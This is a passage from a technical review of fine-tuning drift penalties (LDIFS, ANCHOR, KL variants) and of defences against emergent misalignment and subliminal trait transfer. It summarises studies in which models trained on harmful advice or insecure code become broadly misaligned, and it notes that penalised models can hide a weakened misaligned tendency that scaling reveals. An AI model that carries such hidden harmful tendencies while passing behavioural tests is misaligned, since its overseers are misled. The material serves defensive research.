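In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) measure drift on the fine-tuning examples and use no general data. They developed their method, LDIFS (short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space"), for CLIP's image encoder and trained all the encoder's weights, not an adapter.

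LDIFS passes each training image through both the original encoder and the one being fine-tuned. It takes internal representations from evenly spaced points in each encoder, joins them into one vector per encoder, and penalises the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over the training images. The linear classifier that turns the encoder's output into a label is trained at the same time, but the penalty doesn't apply to it.

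Mukhoti and colleagues measured what they call concept forgetting on image datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning. For each dataset, they trained one linear probe on the original encoder's output and another on the fine-tuned encoder's output. They then subtracted the first probe's accuracy from the second's, so a negative value means that the encoder has forgotten something. They repeated this for ten fine-tuning tasks, including satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers, and the table shows the averages. In all three rows, they first trained the classifier on the original encoder's output.

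| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| Penalty on weight changes (L2-SP) | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Fine-tuning on house numbers caused the most forgetting. Accuracy on the other datasets fell by 8.7 points without a penalty and by 0.3 points with LDIFS. Accuracy on house numbers was about half a point lower with LDIFS than without a penalty.

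Compared with no penalty, LDIFS reduced accuracy on six of the ten fine-tuning tasks, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The averages don't show these losses because accuracy improved on the other four tasks. Most of that gain came from a single dataset of textures, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

Even so, this is a much better tradeoff than the toy calculation would suggest for a penalty on the training inputs, probably in part because the classifier is not penalised. If CLIP's features already separate the classes fairly well, the classifier can do much of the learning while the encoder barely changes. A language model that learns to write new answers usually has no such unpenalised component, so its activations have to change. The choice of $\lambda$ also helped, because the researchers selected it by accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning task, which would have ruled out a value that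 seriously impeded learning.

After fine-tuning on satellite images with LDIFS, the encoder's features also stayed close to the original on images the penalty never covered, including traffic signs and two sets of everyday objects. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that third-party data may be unnecessary. In language models, a penalty on the training texts could likewise reduce the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found, though that shift also helped with the task.

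LDIFS also shows that the distance the weights move is only loosely related to how much the model's behaviour changes. L2-SP kept the encoder's weights closer to their original values than LDIFS did, but LDIFS kept the features closer and forgot less on eight of the ten tasks. In the satellite-image task, applying the penalty to the last layer alone preserved performance on the other datasets far less well than including earlier layers.

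The results held for nine encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, though LDIFS didn't always prevent forgetting completely. In a smaller masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, LDIFS reduced the drop on other datasets from 4.4 points to 0.9. The method also worked over short sequences of tasks. After training on house numbers, everyday objects and aerial scenes in turn, the encoder had lost 6.5 points on house numbers without a penalty and 0.4 with LDIFS.

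All these figures come from newly trained probes, so they measure retained information, not behaviour. That is a reasonable test for an image encoder, because people often train a new classifier for each use. It's less useful for a chatbot, whose users see only its answers. Kaczér and colleagues later evaluated models' answers when they tested LDIFS as a defence against emergent misalignment. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the original features also preserves any biases in the original model.

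### Anchoring a reward model to its starting point

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a drift penalty to reward models in a weak-to-strong setting. In this setting, a small model labels the pairs and a larger model learns from those labels, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The researchers suspected that the larger model learns features specific to its training dataset and loses ones that are useful more broadly.

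Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the squared difference between the last-layer activations of the reward model and those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. It covers only the tokens of the two candidate responses in each training pair, not the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{y \in \{y^a,\, y^b\}} \frac{1}{d\,|y|} \sum_{t \in y} \lVert h_{\theta,t}(x,y) - h_{\theta_0,t}(x,y)\rVert^2$$

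Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^a$ and $y^b$ are the responses, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. In a representative run, the frozen copy increased training time by about 14% and left peak memory use essentially unchanged.

The researchers trained models with LoRA at rank 16 on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, then tested each model on the other datasets in the same group. This measures whether a newly learned skill works on unfamiliar data, whereas the usual retention test measures whether the model has kept an old skill.

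The main example uses the HelpSteer3 dataset. Llama-3.2-1B labelled the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B learned from them. The table shows how often each model picked the better response, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | HelpSteer3 (training) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| No penalty | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
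| Penalty on weight changes, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| ANCHOR, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| ANCHOR, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| ANCHOR, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

ANCHOR improved accuracy even on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where one would expect a penalty to reduce it. The teacher's labels are often wrong, so a model that fits them less closely can be more accurate, which probably explains the improvement. Early stopping also helped, possibly for the same reason, but by less.

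HelpSteer3 was a favourable case for ANCHOR, whose average gain over training without a penalty was 0.9 points across all 24 transfers to an unfamiliar dataset and 1.1 points on the training datasets. One transfer failed outright. Qwen3-8B scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, while its teacher and the unpenalised model both scored 59.4%. Changing the penalty strength or the anchored layer didn't fix this. Training on the correct HelpSteer3 labels gave only 58.4%, so much of the problem seems to be that the two datasets reward different things.

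ANCHOR and LDIFS seem to give conflicting evidence about which layers to anchor. Le and colleagues found that anchoring the last layer did better in eight of nine comparisons with layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues found the last layer alone inadequate. However, LDIFS had to preserve information for unrelated tasks, while ANCHOR had to improve one task, and the reward model computes its score directly from the last layer. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared the last layer alone with a set of layers that included it, while Le and colleagues compared it with middle layers alone. Anchoring earlier layers together with the last one might therefore help a reward model too, but Le and colleagues didn't test that combination.

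Le and colleagues also measured drift, using CKA and a related similarity measure. Models trained with ANCHOR generally drifted less than those trained without it. The best checkpoint used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. A stronger penalty of $10^{-2}$ kept the activations closer to the original model's but gave the lowest accuracy of the three ANCHOR settings on all three datasets.

The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of drift is best. The evidence is consistent with that, since a penalty strength of $10^{-4}$ worked better than no penalty or stronger penalties. But they tried only three strengths, and $10^{-4}$ was the weakest, so the ideal value could be even lower. Of the three penalized models, the one with the least drift performed worst.

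## Penalising changed predictions outside the training domain

A KL penalty limits changes to a model's predictions but, unlike an activation penalty, lets its internal activations change. Applying a KL penalty on text from outside the training domain has confined a harmful behaviour to the domain where the model learned it.

### A model that gives bad advice only about medicine

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, asked why emergent misalignment occurs when a model could just learn the narrow task. To find out, they tried to train a model to learn only that task, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

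Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't solve the problem. The model became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. The researchers had to dilute the bad advice 1 to 12 to get 0% misalignment on the general questions, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty did work. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, keeping the structure as similar as possible. The training loss was the usual next-token loss on the bad medical advice plus a KL penalty on both correct and incorrect answers in the parallel examples. The incorrect answers probably help because they cover the predictions a model makes once it has started to give bad advice.

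With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. One of the researchers says in the discussion under the post that the broadly misaligned versions gave more bad advice on held-out medical questions than their narrow counterparts, so these results aren't evidence that the penalty improved learning of the task.

The researchers compared narrow and broad versions of three kinds of update at layer 24 of a 48-layer chat model: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and a steering vector. Training adjusts the steering vector directly, and the vector shifts the activation by the same amount whatever the text is about. All three kinds of update could make the model narrowly misaligned.

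Without any penalty, training for many epochs on a few examples also produced narrow misalignment. It took about 4 examples at rank 1 and 15 to 25 at rank 32. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad updates in three ways. They first multiplied each trained update by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data. The narrow updates typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad updates. The larger norm fits the earlier toy calculation, in which an update that avoids the penalised input has to be longer. That calculation doesn't account for the higher loss, because in it the longer update learns the task completely.

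The second test added noise to the trained parameters:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here $x$ is the trained vector or matrix, $y$ is noise perpendicular to it, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow updates.

Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from a narrowly misaligned model and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to the broad solution. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. The researchers find the second result less surprising because a strong penalty pushes the model away from the broad solution, whereas removing the penalty only lifts a restriction on a model that already fitted the data fairly well.

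A model with a general tendency to give bad answers fits the medical data better than a model specialised in bad medical advice, which is surprising. One hypothesis from the discussion under the post is that the specialised model has to distinguish medical questions from others. If it assigns only 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical, it has to give some probability to good advice, which raises the loss. The general model doesn't need to make this distinction. A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Someone replied that even slight uncertainty raises the loss, but nobody in the discussion had tested this directly.

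Whatever the reason, a trainer can't use the KL penalty to make a model narrow and then safely continue training on the same data without the penalty.

### Penalising the training examples instead

Soligo and colleagues' penalty conflicts with the task loss only because the same adapter affects text both inside and outside the training domain. A KL or activation penalty on the training examples directly opposes the learning.

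A short calculation shows how strong this conflict can be. At one position in the training text, let $y$ be the correct next token, $p$ the reference model's prediction and $q$ the fine-tuned model's. If the adapter could set each prediction freely, the $q$ that minimises $-\log q(y) + \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ would be

$$q(y) = \frac{1 + \lambda p(y)}{1+\lambda}, \qquad q(v) = \frac{\lambda p(v)}{1+\lambda} \quad \text{for } v \neq y$$

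Suppose the reference gives the correct token 1% and some other token 99%. At $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise gives the correct token 50.5% and the other 49.5%. At $\lambda = 2$, the split is 34% and 66%, so the model keeps its old answer however long it trains. This may be why such a penalty kept Kaczér and colleagues' models from learning arithmetic with swapped operators.

Some papers use this penalty unchanged, including *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Others try to reduce the conflict. *Mask the Target* (Xu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the correct token out of the comparison. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty to zero during training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) penalises only changes to the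 model's reasoning and leaves its actions free to change.

| Study | Penalised predictions | Weight | Trained parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Answers in non-medical domains | $10^6$ for the best steering vector | Steering vector or one-layer LoRA | Bad medical advice |
| Elcock and colleagues | Training answers | 0.05 to 0.5 | All weights of two 3B models | Maths or code |
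| Xu and colleagues | Training answers without the correct token | 1 | LoRA and variants in 0.5B and 7B models | Maths or biomedical text |
| Yanagisawa and colleagues | Training answers | 1 for the first epoch, then falling to 0 | LoRA in 1.5B to 8B models | Number sequences or maths |
| Sandha and colleagues | Reasoning in the training examples | 100 | LoRA in a 120B model | Coding with tools |

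### Leaving out the correct token

Xu and colleagues' method works as follows at each position in a training answer:

1. Remove the correct token from both models' predictions.
2. Rescale the remaining probabilities in each prediction so that they add up to 1.
3. Penalise the KL divergence between the two rescaled predictions.

Suppose the reference gives the correct token 10% and two others 60% and 30%, and training changes these to 70%, 20% and 10%. The ordinary KL penalty is 0.79. The masked penalty is zero because the first of the other two tokens is still twice as likely as the second.

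The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mathematical reasoning dataset that appeared after the model's training cutoff. They tested retention on Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) and on LAMBADA, which tests word prediction over long passages. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The percentages show how much perplexity rose on the retention texts.

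| Training | Maths perplexity | WikiText rise | LAMBADA rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.21 | – | – |
| LoRA, no penalty | 3.05 | 37% | 42% |
| Penalty on important weights (EWC) | 3.01 | 28% | 31% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 2.86 | 10% | 12% |
| Masked KL penalty | 2.87 | 4% | 2% |

Both KL penalties protected the model's behaviour on general text that they didn't cover, so a penalty on the training examples can work without outside data. The model also learned the maths better with either penalty, probably because the unpenalised adapter overfitted.

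The results support the masking argument less directly than expected. If the ordinary penalty obstructed the task, it should have produced higher maths perplexity than the masked penalty, but its perplexity was marginally lower. Masking did improve retention, though part of that improvement may come from a stronger penalty on the other tokens. The ordinary KL divergence gives less weight to disagreement about those tokens when the reference model is confident in the correct one. Xu and colleagues remove this down-weighting, which they acknowledge also raises the effective $\lambda$.

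For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on biomedical papers, the masked penalty did reduce learning. Fine-tuning lowered target perplexity from 7.18 to 6.43 without the penalty and to 6.55 with it, about 15% less improvement. Without the penalty, perplexity rose by 18% on WikiText and 33% on LAMBADA. With the penalty, it fell by 2% and 0.5% respectively. The penalty increased training time by 18% and memory use by 10%.

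Xu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using validation text from the same two retention sets, which favours the results on those sets. But the penalty also preserved other abilities, even though they didn't retune $\lambda$. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned 7B model on the biomedical papers lowered its refusal rate by 11 to 16 points without the penalty and changed it by at most 0.8 points with the penalty. The researchers didn't test the penalty on data that causes emergent misalignment. In that data, the harmful tokens are the correct ones, so masking would let fine-tuning make them more likely.

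### Lifting the penalty partway through

The cat-loving model that Minder and colleagues studied is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from teacher-model outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved a certain animal. They had it continue number sequences or solve school maths problems, and removed any output that mentioned the animal. They then trained a student, built on the same model, on the remaining outputs. To measure this preference, they asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and recorded the probability that the answer began with that animal.

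Averaged over five models and all checkpoints, training on the number sequences raised this probability by 3.0 percentage points without a penalty and 0.2 with it. For the maths solutions, the rises were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Maths accuracy improved by almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0), though Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty. The results varied widely between models. In Gemma-3-4B, training on the maths solutions raised the probability by 13.3 points without the penalty and 4.1 with it, while other models hardly acquired the trait even without the penalty.

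A second experiment is easier to interpret because the trait is visible in the training data. The teacher solved maths problems in French, and the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned from its solutions. The researchers asked the student 100 ordinary questions in English. The table gives the percentage of answers in French, averaged over training, and the accuracy on maths problems.

| KL penalty | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
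|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty during only the first of three epochs prevented most of the French answers and reduced the final maths accuracy by less than 3 points. A constant penalty prevented slightly more of them but also prevented most of the maths learning, as one would expect from its conflict with the task loss.

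These results are hard to reconcile with those of Soligo and colleagues, whose models became broadly misaligned again after the penalty was removed. Yanagisawa and colleagues' student trained for two more epochs on French solutions and still mostly answered in English. They don't know how the early penalty works. They also tried to transmit misalignment subliminally but couldn't do so reliably, so we can conclude little from their results about whether a temporary penalty would prevent it. Until someone tests this, Soligo and colleagues' reversion experiment is the better guide for harmful training data.

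### Penalising drift in the reasoning

Sandha and colleagues wanted to improve how NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 acts in coding tasks without changing how it reasons. They trained it on successful attempts by a stronger model. They applied the task loss only to action tokens, such as tool calls, and the drift penalty only to the reasoning before them. They applied neither to tool outputs or earlier turns.

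For the reasoning tokens of example $i$, the penalty is

$$k_3(R_i) = e^{R_i} - R_i - 1$$

where $R_i$ is the average of $\log p_{\text{ref}} - \log p_{\text{ft}}$, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token in the text. For small changes it is about $R_i^2/2$. It doesn't compare full predictions, and because it averages before squaring, changes in opposite directions can cancel. If half the tokens become more likely by some amount in log-probability and the other half less likely by the same amount, the penalty is zero. Sandha and colleagues accept this because small rounding and routing differences in their model shift individual tokens a lot. In a smaller model, a separate penalty on each token increased the gradient norm about tenfold.

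The fine-tuned model passed 69.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 63.3% for the original model on the same test setup. It used about as much reasoning per call as before, with a median of 2,055 tokens compared with 2,144. The researchers think the reasoning stayed the same mainly because it was never a training target and the weight update was tiny. They consider the penalty a safeguard rather than the main cause, because it made up less than 0.5% of the loss.

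The penalty's share of the loss is a misleading measure of its influence, though. With a weight of 100, the penalty added between 0.0001 and 0.0006 to the loss, while training improved the loss on actions by about 0.0005 per token once the weights had begun to move. The penalty was therefore comparable in size to the improvement it was traded off against. The researchers may still be right about its role, but testing that would require a run without the penalty.

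### What happens inside the model

A KL penalty restricts activations only indirectly, so they may still drift considerably. Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths or code, with and without the penalty, and tested them for refusal, truthfulness, bias, power-seeking and other aspects of alignment. Across 112 measurements, the average change was 4.7 percentage points without a penalty, 4.3 at a weight of 0.05 and 2.3 at 0.5. The penalty also undid some improvements. The researchers don't report how well the penalised models learned maths or code, so we can't tell how much the penalty limited that learning.

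Elcock and colleagues measured how far apart the model's activations are for opposite examples of a concept. For refusal, they took the distance between the average activations for two contrasting groups of prompts and divided it by the same distance in the original model. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, the ratio was 0.87 at a KL weight of 0.05 and 0.92 at higher weights, so a stronger penalty on predictions partly reduced this form of drift. Like CKA, the measure doesn't register a shift that is the same for every prompt. They ran each setting once, and they trained all the weights, so LoRA might behave differently.

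They also found that when the model was fine-tuned without a penalty, some of its behaviours moved away from the original model's and then partly returned, while its activations kept moving away.

More worryingly, Soligo and colleagues found that with too low a KL weight, some of their fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the trained parameters, which produced broad misalignment. The penalty had made the harmful direction too weak to affect the answers but had not removed it. At higher weights, scaling up the parameters no longer had this effect. Anyone who uses an output penalty against a harmful tendency should therefore repeat this check, because a model can score perfectly on the behavioural test whether the tendency is absent or only weakened.

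If an activation penalty applies to a single layer, adapters in later layers can change the answer without changing the penalised activation. A KL penalty covers those changes because every layer contributes to the prediction.

The steering vector results suggest a second advantage of penalising changed predictions. A steering vector shifts the activation at layer 24 equally for a medical question and a financial one, so the later layers must turn this shift into bad advice about medicine alone. A squared-difference penalty at layer 24 would depend only on the vector's norm, and the broad solutions typically needed a smaller norm than the narrow ones, so the penalty would tend to favour broad misalignment. Yet the broad solution had about twice the narrow one's KL divergence from the original model, on both general and medical questions. Soligo and colleagues didn't train with an activation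 penalty, so this remains a prediction, and a penalty at a later layer might do better.

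## Five defences against emergent misalignment compared

Kaczér and colleagues tested two drift penalties, a KL penalty and an activation penalty, and three other defences on the same harmful training data. The KL penalty prevented most of the emergent misalignment, but the models also learned much less of the training task. The activation penalty had no visible effect, probably because it was too weak. Adding a little ordinary training data prevented about as much misalignment as the KL penalty and barely reduced learning.

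### The training data, the tests and the defences

The researchers fine-tuned the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA adapters, separately on each of four datasets. One is Betley and colleagues' set of coding tasks with insecure answers. The other three contain innocent questions about law, medicine and security with subtly harmful answers, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples.

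Every fine-tuned model answered 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions from its training domain. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, using the alignment and coherence thresholds described earlier. Misaligned answers to the general questions indicate emergent misalignment, while those in the training domain indicate that the model learned its task. The researchers want the training-domain rate to stay high because a harmful task, such as giving harmful legal advice, is a proxy for whatever a customer wants to teach, and companies that sell fine-tuning need a defence that lets their customers' models learn.

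The five defences, with the settings used for the main 7B results, are:

- **KL penalty.** The weight is $\lambda = 0.1$.
- **LDIFS.** The activation penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues developed for image encoders, here applied to the residual stream at every fifth layer with $\lambda = 1$.
- **Persona-vector steering.** During training, the researchers add five times an "evil" direction to the activations at layer 20, and they remove it afterwards. If the evil shift is already there, training has less reason to build it into the weights.
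- **Inoculation prompting.** The training prompts begin with "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and later prompts don't. The instruction accounts for the harmful answers, so the model has less reason to become harmful without it.
- **Interleaving.** The researchers mix ordinary requests with helpful answers into the training data, adding 5% more examples. They take these from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset.

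Both penalties measure drift on the harmful training examples, unlike Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty, which covered text from other domains.

### Results for the 7B model

The table gives percentages of answers. The last two columns are simple averages over the four datasets. Interleaving++ is a version of interleaving with selected data, described below.

| Defence | Legal: general misaligned | Legal: in-domain misaligned | Legal: general incoherent | All four: general misaligned | All four: in-domain misaligned |
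|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29 | 22.73 | 22.67 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 8.73 | 2.25 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 26.75 | 22.03 | 19.92 | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona-vector steering | 1.00 | 3.93 | 5.67 | 0.8 | 22.8 |
| Interleaving | 2.33 | 21.20 | 19.97 | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.79 | 21.73 | 15.02 | 1.0 | 36.3 |

On average, the KL penalty removed 92% of the general misalignment and 46% of the in-domain misalignment, so it did more than slow all learning equally, as it does in the one-direction toy model. But the scoring could exaggerate the difference, because modestly weakening a general tendency could lift most answers above the judge's alignment threshold without removing the tendency. Soligo and colleagues found such a hidden tendency when they scaled up models trained with too weak a KL penalty.

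The penalty may also reduce learning more than the in-domain column shows. Without a defence, 31.87% of the in-domain legal answers were incoherent, compared with 0.63% after training on good legal answers. The harmful training answers are fluent, so the judge probably marked some dangerous advice as incoherent. If so, some of the answers counted as incoherent are also signs of learning. Misaligned and incoherent answers together made up 54.6% of the in-domain legal answers without a defence, 55.6% with Interleaving++ and 12.6% with the KL penalty.

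Persona-vector steering reduced in-domain misalignment even more on the legal data. However, in-domain misalignment is a poor measure of how much the model learned here, because the steering targets harmful behaviour. On the insecure code, steering left the in-domain rate almost unchanged, at 51.28% compared with 51.60%.

Each of these rates comes from a single training run, and the differences between the best defences are too small to rank them. If the general rates come from 2,400 answers each, as their rounding suggests, steering and Interleaving++ differ by five answers on the legal data.

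### Was LDIFS ineffective or too weak?

The appendix has results for both penalties at five strengths. These are the percentages of misaligned answers from the 7B model after training on the legal data:

| $\lambda$ | KL: general | KL: in-domain | LDIFS: general | LDIFS: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 26.83 | 21.50 |
| 0.03 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 26.00 | 21.37 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 26.89 | 20.43 |
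| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 25.33 | 22.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 26.75 | 22.03 |

Over this range, the KL penalty went from having little effect to preventing nearly all learning. LDIFS changed nothing on this dataset or the other three. Holding the activations still should make the task harder to learn, even if it doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. LDIFS didn't make it harder, which suggests that it barely restricted the activations.

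It is unclear why the activation penalty had so little effect. The published formula sums squared differences over every token and thousands of activation entries, which should give a very large penalty even at $\lambda = 0.01$. The code may average them instead, or something else may have weakened the penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show that activation penalties can't prevent emergent misalignment. A fair test would raise $\lambda$ until in-domain learning begins to suffer, as it did with the KL penalty, and then measure misalignment on the general questions.

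If LDIFS had almost no effect, the five runs in its sweep are close to repeats of the undefended run and show how much the results vary by chance. General misalignment on the legal data stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%, so the drop to around 2% with the KL penalty is far too large to be noise. Incoherence varied more, from 19% to 29% on the code data, so a difference of several points between two defences means little. The runs all used the same random seed, and results would probably vary more across different seeds.

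The KL results also show that no single strength suits every dataset. On insecure code, $\lambda = 0.03$ cut general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and left the in-domain rate nearly unchanged at 50.23%. On the legal data, the same strength left 18.38% of the general answers misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues chose 0.1 because it removed more than 90% of emergent misalignment while preserving some in-domain learning. This was stronger than necessary for the code data, where it halved the in-domain rate.

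### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

To test whether the defences interfere with legitimate learning, the researchers made an arithmetic task called OpSwap, in which the symbols change meaning. In tier 0 they have their normal meanings. Tier 1 swaps plus and times, so "4 + 2" is 8. Tier 2 also swaps minus and divide, and tier 3 gives each of the four symbols the meaning of another. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

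| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| No defence | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Interleaving | 36.2 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 |

With the KL penalty, the model got better at ordinary arithmetic but learned nothing in the other tiers. The conflict between the penalty and the task loss, calculated in the previous section, explains only part of this failure. By that formula, a correct token could still reach a probability of about 91% at $\lambda = 0.1$, even if it was very unlikely under the original model. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, for example if the code summed it over tokens but averaged the task loss. The legal results also suggest this, because the formula allows 77% at $\lambda = 0.3$, yet the model learned almost nothing.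 Alternatively, the penalty may have slowed learning so much that one epoch wasn't enough.

The KL penalty did no such harm on FoQA, a set of questions about passages in Faroese. Exact-match accuracy was 44.55% with the penalty and 41.60% without a defence. Kaczér and colleagues chose this task because Faroese rarely appears in post-training data. The original model scored 0%, but each answer is a phrase from the passage, so the model may have found some of the right phrases without giving them in the required form. If so, fine-tuning had less to change than the scores imply.

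The researchers caution that the three-point improvement may not be significant. However, they later repeated the undefended training five times and got an average of 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71, so three points is more than ordinary variation between runs. In the same set of repeated experiments, training with persona-vector steering gave 48.91%, which supports the view that steering doesn't block supervised learning in general. The researchers don't know why steering helped, but suggest that it may reduce overfitting.

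Steering gave a very different result under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school maths problems with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They tested it on 100 held-out problems. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Training | Accuracy |
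|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.3% ± 1.7 |
| GRPO, no defence | 90.7% ± 2.9 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% ± 0.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.3 | 78.3% ± 2.9 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 61.3% ± 2.4 |
| Persona-vector steering, strength 1 | 66.0% ± 10.0 |
| Persona-vector steering, strength 5 | 38.3% ± 10.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% ± 4.4 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 91.3% ± 3.4 |

At a weight of 0.1, the KL penalty lowered the score by three points, about as much as undefended runs varied. At a weight of 1, it removed the whole improvement from training. Strong steering left the model much worse than it was before training. Steering can't spoil the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, because they are already written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers with the evil direction added, and so many of these were wrong that there were few correct ones to reinforce.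 This experiment measures only how much the defences harm performance, since maths problems don't cause emergent misalignment.

### Choosing the ordinary data

Plain interleaving picks ordinary examples without regard to what misalignment does to the model. Interleaving++ looks for the examples that a misaligned model handles worst:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the model on harmful data (three, in the researchers' cost estimate).
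2. Run these copies and the original model on a pool of ordinary examples, and record how well each predicts the answers.
3. Prefer the examples for which the misaligned copies' loss exceeds the original's by the most.
4. Discard refusals, and mix the chosen examples into the fine-tuning data.

Training on an answer that aligned and misaligned models predict equally well does little to correct misalignment. A large gap between their predictions means that emergent misalignment makes the answer less likely, so training on it directly counters the unwanted change. Without the refusal filter, refusals would probably rank near the top, because misaligned models refuse less.

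Selecting the data takes little compute per customer if the provider reuses it. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 customers' fine-tuning runs. Their estimate excludes training the three misaligned copies, which would add about 2.4 GPU-hours, or 3% of the total, if each takes as much compute as a customer's run. The added examples also make every run 5% longer.

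With the 7B model, selection reduced general misalignment on all four datasets and also reduced incoherence. Its advantage is less clear in the 32B model, where the researchers again ran each setting once:

| Defence, 32B model | Legal: general | Legal: in-domain | Medical: general | Medical: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.83 | 31.33 | 35.42 | 64.33 |
| KL penalty | 5.83 | 7.67 | 2.50 | 37.67 |
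| Persona-vector steering | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Inoculation prompting | 4.50 | 14.88 | 5.79 | 44.59 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 3.21 | 28.37 | 11.33 | 59.13 |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 4.01 | 27.17 | 7.89 | 59.20 |
| Interleaving++, 20% | 0.33 | 25.97 | 1.17 | 58.80 |

At 5%, the selected data did better than unselected data on medicine and code but slightly worse on law and security. Selection without the refusal filter was clearly worse than no selection on three of the four datasets. Raising the amount to 20% made Interleaving++ very effective and preserved most of the in-domain learning. Inoculation prompting fell between interleaving and the KL penalty on in-domain learning.

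Persona-vector steering almost completely prevented the larger model from learning the harmful legal and medical advice. A provider might welcome this, but it would be a problem for someone studying a narrowly misaligned model.

### Added data as a rival to a penalty

One version of interleaving is, mathematically, almost the same thing as a drift penalty on neutral text. In on-policy interleaving, the original model writes the answers to the ordinary requests. Let $p$ be the original model's prediction and $q$ the fine-tuned model's. If the original model samples its answers from $p$ without further filtering, the expected loss on a token is

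$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) + H(p)$$

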